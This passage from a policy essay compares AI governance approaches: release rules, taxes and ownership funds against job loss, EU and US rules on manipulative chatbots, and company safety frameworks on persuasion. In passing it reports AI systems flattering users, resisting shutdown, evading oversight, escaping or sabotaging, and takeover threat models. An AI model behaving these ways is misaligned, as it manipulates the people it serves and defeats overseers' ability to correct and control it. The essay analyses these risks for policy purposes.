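Rules about release leave another gap, because a company can use a model for its own research without releasing it. European duties generally begin when a developer puts a model on the market. California requires large developers to submit summaries of the risks from internal use to the state, but they don't need approval for that use. A strict rule on release could make things worse if companies responded by keeping their strongest models for their own research, where fewer outsiders would examine them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026)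 reports that Anthropic now thinks rules on dangerous models may need to be combined with measures on research speed. Amodei's plan would also cover internal use.

### Why replacement needs other policies

None of these rules would do much to stop AI from replacing people. People would lose their jobs because the model worked well, so safeguards wouldn't help. There is also no single threshold to set, since the capability needed varies by job. A price cut on an old model might also eliminate more jobs than the release of a better one.

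An economic trigger would fit better. A government could promise to act if wages fell below a certain share of national income, or if it came to depend on AI companies for too much of its tax revenue, a dependence that Drago and Laine treat as a warning sign. But these figures change slowly, and workers might lose much of their bargaining power before the figures moved.

Most proposals therefore try to share the income from AI. In May 2025 Amodei suggested to Axios a "token tax", under which AI companies would pay perhaps 3% of their revenue to the government for redistribution. If the companies earned $1 trillion a year from Americans, the tax would raise $30 billion a year, or about $115 for each of 260 million adults.

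A 3% tax on AI would hardly slow the replacement of workers. If a company can replace a $50,000 employee with a $10,000 AI system, the tax adds $300 to the cost. The tax would have to reach 400% to remove the saving. At that level it would also discourage using AI for useful work that no person was doing, and companies would try to run their AI in countries without the tax.

Shared ownership would give people an income that grew with companies' profits. In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman proposed a fund that would pay every adult, financed by a tax on land and by large American companies, which would contribute shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year. If such a fund owned a fifth of companies that together made $5 trillion a year in profit, and it paid out its full share, each of the 260 million American adults would get about $3,800 a year. This wouldn't replace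 a salary, but it's far more than the token tax would provide. A national fund would do nothing for people in countries without large AI companies.

Alaska has a small version of this, a fund built on oil money that has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. When oil revenue collapsed in 2016, the governor cut the dividend by about half, despite its popularity. This supports Kulveit's worry that redistribution makes citizens depend on the government. Shares in people's own names would be harder to take away than a yearly payment and could come with votes on how the companies behave, though many people might sell them.

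Money alone wouldn't restore people's power to strike, which is one reason to prefer Gene Sperling's goal of keeping them in work. A capability rule doesn't have to take effect until a test result triggers it, but people have to win a share in AI's profits, or a guarantee of work, while employers and governments still need them.

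## Policies tied to how AI is used, and where the two approaches conflict

No capability threshold would have caught the flattery in GPT-4o in April 2025, because making a model flatter people doesn't make it more capable. People who worry about influence therefore want rules based on how companies design AI products, what people use them for, and how many people they reach. In terms of the earlier formula, a ban on manipulative design lowers the average effect (*e*), a limit on political uses lowers the share of users who see a message (*s*), and extra duties for the most popular products apply where the number of users (*N*) is largest.

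The European Union's Digital Services Act already bases some requirements on how many people use a service, regardless of how capable its software is. Online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, must assess and reduce the risks they pose to elections, public debate and mental health.

### The European ban on manipulation

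The EU AI Act bans AI systems that manipulate people, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out what a regulator has to show:

- Somebody sold, supplied or used the AI system.
- The system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- These distorted people's behaviour so much that they made a decision they would not otherwise have made.
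- The result was significant harm, or was reasonably likely to be.
- There is a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm.

The ban applies even if the company didn't intend any of this, though it may not apply if the effect was incidental and the company took suitable precautions. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or poverty. The European Commission's examples include a toy that keeps children playing by setting them increasingly risky challenges. An ordinary music service that recommends songs to suit the listener's mood is legal. So is a chatbot that makes things up by mistake, if its provider has warned users that this can happen.

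The ban works best against large effects on identifiable people, such as a chatbot that talks a pensioner out of her savings. It is harder to apply to a feed that moves millions of people by a thirtieth of a standard deviation, since no single user's behaviour changes much and nobody can identify the harm. The Commission's guidelines count scale and cumulative effects when judging whether harm is significant, so a regulator could try to apply the ban to such a feed, but it would need evidence like that from the feed experiments, which required thousands of volunteers and months of work.

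### Companions, labels and consumer law

California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, has narrower and more practical requirements. Operators must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. When operators know that a user is a child, they must remind the child at least every three hours that the companion isn't human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

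The European act also requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines, unless this is obvious, and requires anyone who publishes a deepfake to say so. Labels are easy to add and hard to object to, but they don't seem to make people less open to persuasion. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy. They told some that an AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. Most people believed the labels, but the messages moved opinion by nearly ten percentage points on average regardless of the label. Cheng and colleagues found a similar result with flattery.

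People may still have a right to know what they are talking to, and a label could stop a fake video from passing as news. But as a defence against influence, there is better evidence for accuracy instructions than for labels. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, these instructions made AI much worse at promoting conspiracy theories but not at debunking them. However, a propagandist running an open model on his own computer can leave the instructions out.

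Under American consumer law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive or unfair practices without relying on a label or a threshold. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had also subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month Axios reported that the FTC was demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives.

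In the 2026 inquiry, officials are using a law written for misleading advertisements to examine safety incidents at frontier companies, which shows how flexible this power is. A company that secretly made its assistant favour one party while calling it neutral might also be deceiving its customers. But consumer law mostly deals with injuries to buyers after they happen, and no customer has an obvious complaint if everyone's essays become more alike.

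### Suppliers and staff for public bodies

In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to guard against becoming dependent on one AI supplier, for instance by making sure they can move their data to another.

An agency with two AI suppliers could still lose both on the same day, because export controls like those that made Anthropic suspend two models could stop both companies from serving a foreign government. If each supplier had a 5% chance of cutting the agency off in a given year, and the causes were unrelated, the chance of losing both would be 0.25%. A shared cause would make it higher. Switzerland has a partial answer in Apertus, a model that two of its public universities and its national supercomputing centre released in 2025. Anyone can download it, so no supplier can take it away, though it is much weaker than a frontier model.

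Variety does less to prevent shared mistakes, as the example of the 101 voters showed. An agency that needs its officials to catch errors would probably gain more from training them to check an assistant's work.

Courts and agencies also need more people, and getting them can take years. In December 2024 President Biden vetoed a bill that would have added 66 federal judgeships, increasing the number of trial judges by about a tenth. Even that increase seems small compared with the 158% rise in docket entries from cases without lawyers, although such cases are still a minority.

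Regulators are short of staff too. When the EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of its *Safety & Security Chapter* asked for 100 people in the Commission's AI safety unit and 200 to implement the AI Act as a whole. They wanted the Commission to recruit as Britain's AISI does, by using headhunters and offering pay that is unusually high for government.

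### Is persuasion a dangerous capability?

OpenAI and Google have answered this question differently. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and autonomy. A model reached the highest level, "critical", if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI could release only models that scored "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place. By April 2025, OpenAI's recent models had reached medium on persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

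That month OpenAI dropped persuasion from the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework now covers only risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To be tracked, a risk must also be plausible, measurable, new since about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not meet its criteria and that many of the problems it poses needed "solutions at a systemic or societal level". It said it would rely on its ban on using its products to manipulate political views, investigations of misuse, and support for laws that make the origin of AI content traceable.

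OpenAI did not say which criteria persuasion failed. Measurability is unlikely to be the reason, since researchers had measured persuasion in many experiments and OpenAI had been scoring it for over a year. Severity is a more likely reason, because OpenAI defines it by deaths and financial damage, and a stolen election would not count unless it led to a war or a crash. The requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable also excludes most of the harms people fear from AI influence, because these build up slowly and can often be reversed. The decision therefore follows fairly well from OpenAI's definitions, and the disagreement is over whether a framework for severe risks should define them that way.

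Critics noticed the change at once. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna, an AI policy research lead, as saying that OpenAI appeared to be "shifting its approach". Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI still has to respond itself, even if society needs to respond too. He asked OpenAI's model o3 to assess the reasoning, and it recommended restoring persuasion at least as a subject for research. The old rule would have blocked a model's release if its persuasion score had risen one more level. This gave OpenAI a commercial reason to drop the rule, but there is no evidence that it did so for that reason.

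Five months later Google DeepMind (2025) did the opposite by adding a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests, some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2026) describes one study that randomly assigned people to a control condition without AI or to a model that tried to steer them, with or without explicit instructions to do so. The study measured how well manipulation worked and how readily the model attempted it. These can differ, since a model might be good at manipulation but rarely attempt it.

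Google's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the threshold but calls it "exploratory". A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough to make severe harm more likely than it would be without generative AI. Google gives no number for "substantially". It recommends only moderate protection against theft for such a model, because the harm would come slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI gave a similar reason for dropping the category.

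OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026, when new laws led it to publish its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The document explains how OpenAI complies with California's law and the European code, and names harmful manipulation as one of four risks. It describes three levels of danger for each of the other three risks but none for manipulation, for which it says that monitoring misuse after release may work better than testing models beforehand. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for the most serious risks. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was also revising the Preparedness Framework, but because a model had come close to its critical threshold for cyberattacks.

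The European code requires more than either company's text provides. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the code is voluntary but offers developers of the most capable models a recognised way to comply with the AI Act, which the Commission has been able to enforce against them since August 2026. Companies that sign must assess four risks, including the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. For each risk, they must define measurable levels of danger based on what a model can do, including at least one level that the model has not yet reached.

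| Document | Place of persuasion | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Tracked, with four levels | No release above "medium" after safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No longer tracked | Usage rules and investigations of misuse |
| Google, April 2026 | One exploratory threshold | Tests before release, safeguards if a model reaches it |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | Named as a risk, no levels described | Mostly monitoring after release |
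| EU code, July 2025 | One of four required risks | Measurable levels based on capability |

Google's single threshold may satisfy the code if Google can explain how it measures that threshold. OpenAI's published text doesn't seem to satisfy the code, but it is only a summary, and the full version that the Commission receives may contain more. The companies that signed the code are still working out the details. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of signatories has discussed how to identify manipulation scenarios.

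OpenAI is partly right. Harm from influence depends heavily on reach and post-training, so a test of a model's persuasive ability will miss much of it. For example, a model can pass every such test and still flatter 500 million people. Testing is still worthwhile because greater capability makes models more persuasive, but it needs other safeguards alongside it. Monitoring after release can't help if someone copies an open model, and it depends on the company noticing manipulation that victims often miss.

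The code has the opposite weakness. It lists a model's reach among the factors that can worsen a risk, but it covers only risks specific to the most capable models, and its drafters expected just 5 to 15 companies to fall under it. A companion app with 30 million lonely users would probably not be covered if it ran on a less capable model, though the ban on manipulation and the consumer laws would still apply.

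### Where the two approaches get in each other's way

A pause on stronger models leaves existing ones in use. When Anthropic paused its releases in November 2026, people kept using the chatbots they already had. A pause could also keep a harmful product on the market longer if its replacement would have behaved better, as GPT-5.2 did with conspiracy theories. Newer models don't always behave better, but a pause should at least let companies keep correcting the behaviour of models they have already released.

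Rules on public products have the reverse problem, because they protect customers from deception and so don't cover models used only inside a company. Google's safeguards against manipulation apply only when it releases a model externally. OpenAI's governance framework covers internal use in some cases, mainly where a model might evade oversight. Like strict rules on release, costly product rules could also encourage companies to use their best systems only internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes isolating models during research and closely monitoring their behaviour in internal use. These measures are voluntary and address a different danger than product rules do.

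The approaches also conflict over how many companies should build AI. A smaller number of frontier developers is easier to inspect and to bring into an agreement to slow down, but it also means more people rely on the same assistant. If users are split evenly between five assistants, two people chosen at random have a one in five chance of using the same one. With two assistants, the chance is one in two. This increase matters less if the five assistants were already similar, and assistants trained on the same text in much the same way might already share most of their errors. A smaller number of suppliers would also have more power over the governments that depend on them.

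Open models sharpen this conflict. They give public bodies an independent supply of AI and let outsiders study how a model works, both of which help reduce dependence. But nobody can recall a model after its release, so a mistake about its capabilities would be permanent. Open models also divide people who worry about AI's influence, because propagandists can remove the safeguards.

### Resilience instead of restriction

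In the essay version of *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue firmly against what they call nonproliferation, meaning attempts to limit who can build or obtain powerful AI. They think such limits would be very hard to enforce, because the knowledge is widespread and the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling. They also think the limits would concentrate power and create single points of failure. If everyone depended on a few models, one flaw could affect all the products built on them.

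They prefer resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. One of their arguments uses phishing, in which a criminal sends a convincing email to steal a password. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud. The defences that work come after the email is written, in the software that scans incoming mail and the systems that limit what a thief can do with one password. The same reasoning applies to much of the concern about influence. A model can't distinguish one citizen's comment on a planning proposal from the 8,000th copy in a campaign, but the agency that receives all the comments might be able to.

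Resilience is also useful under almost any forecast. A hospital that can run without its computers for a week is better protected against criminals, software failures, and an AI system that has broken into its network. People can therefore support hospitals practising this whether they expect an AI takeover in 2028 or never.

Resilience depends on recovering from harm, but nobody would be in a position to recover from a successful takeover. Better defences might still make the fifth premise of Carlsmith's argument, that a takeover would succeed, less likely. But if AI can soon find flaws faster than hospitals and power companies can fix them, only some limit on development or access would give society time to catch up. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect progress to be that fast outside the laboratory. The choice between resilience and restriction therefore depends largely on the capability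 forecasts, and on how much one would give up to guard against their being wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor's kind of resilience would help institutions survive accidents and attacks, but it would not necessarily prevent replacement, because an economy can be very hard to disrupt and still not need most of its people.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The two approaches also conflict in public debate. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) collects versions of the argument that talk of extinction diverts attention and money from the harm AI already does. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made this argument. Gebru calls such talk a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. Thorstad adds that it lets companies present themselves as careful while avoiding pressure over their current products, and that politicians can use it in the same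 way.

*Big bang, low bar* replies to the Nature editorial with a basic principle of risk management: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. This is a good answer to people who dismiss extinction as speculative, but it doesn't answer the complaint about distraction, because a real risk can still get too much attention.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the complaint on 10,800 people, mostly Americans and the rest British. In three experiments in the first half of 2024, some participants read five headlines, each with an opening line, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content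 differed.

The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, which people in every group thought AI was more likely to cause than a catastrophe. In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they occurred, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment.

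This is good evidence that a few frightening headlines don't displace people's other worries. But participants could rate every risk as highly as they liked, while legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, makes this point, noting that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, takes long-term risks seriously but thinks superintelligence gets outsized attention while existing models urgently need rules.

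Governments' actions so far give little support to the charge of distraction. Within about two weeks in the autumn of 2025, California's governor signed the state's laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models and on companion chatbots. The European code lists manipulation alongside loss of control. This doesn't rule out distraction, because nobody knows what legislators would have passed if they had heard less about extinction.

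OpenAI's decision on persuasion is a better example for the critics. After the company defined severe harm in terms of deaths and financial losses, influence no longer qualified for its most demanding safety process. OpenAI said it would still address persuasion outside that process, but it set no thresholds there and no rule against release.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children did most to make them want to act, while existential risk did least in every demographic group. This suggests that campaigners who worry about takeover might win more support by talking about children and chatbots, but the resulting laws could then address those issues rather than takeover. The test also came before the companies' own staff gave their warnings in the autumn of 2026, and people may respond more strongly to existential risk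 when those building the technology warn of it than when it is presented as an abstract possibility.

### Measures that serve both concerns

Some policies would help whichever concern turns out to be more serious.

| Measure | Use against displacement | Use against influence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with access to internal models and usage data | They see dangerous abilities before release | They see effects on users that the company has missed or ignored | Privacy and trade secrets |
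| Compulsory incident reports | Reveal escapes and sabotage | Reveal delusions, flattery and propaganda | Slow harms have no single incident |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Staff can report an unsafe internal model | Staff can report a design that hooks or misleads users | Retaliation is hard to prove |
| Persuasion trials with human participants | Show whether an AI could win supporters for itself | Show whether it manipulates people | Lasting effects take months to measure |
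| Staff who can do the work without AI | People can take decisions back | Someone can recognise a bad answer | It costs more than relying on AI |

Most of these policies already exist in a form designed for one concern. California's incident-reporting rule covers incidents such as stolen models and loss of control that lead to injury or death, so an update that makes a chatbot more flattering to half a billion people wouldn't count. Legislators could widen the definition of an incident without creating a new agency. Amodei's plan to put independent evaluators inside companies could also include someone who studies users. With access to conversation records, that person could repeat Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude on every large chatbot.

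Keeping skilled staff is the hardest of the five to sustain, because the benefit doesn't show in a normal year. A ministry that pays ten people to draft regulations without AI will look wasteful beside one that pays none. It could justify the cost by giving them regular work that only they can do, such as redrafting a random sample of the AI's work from scratch and comparing the results. The ministry would then learn how often its AI is wrong, and would keep ten people who could take over if the AI became unavailable or untrustworthy.
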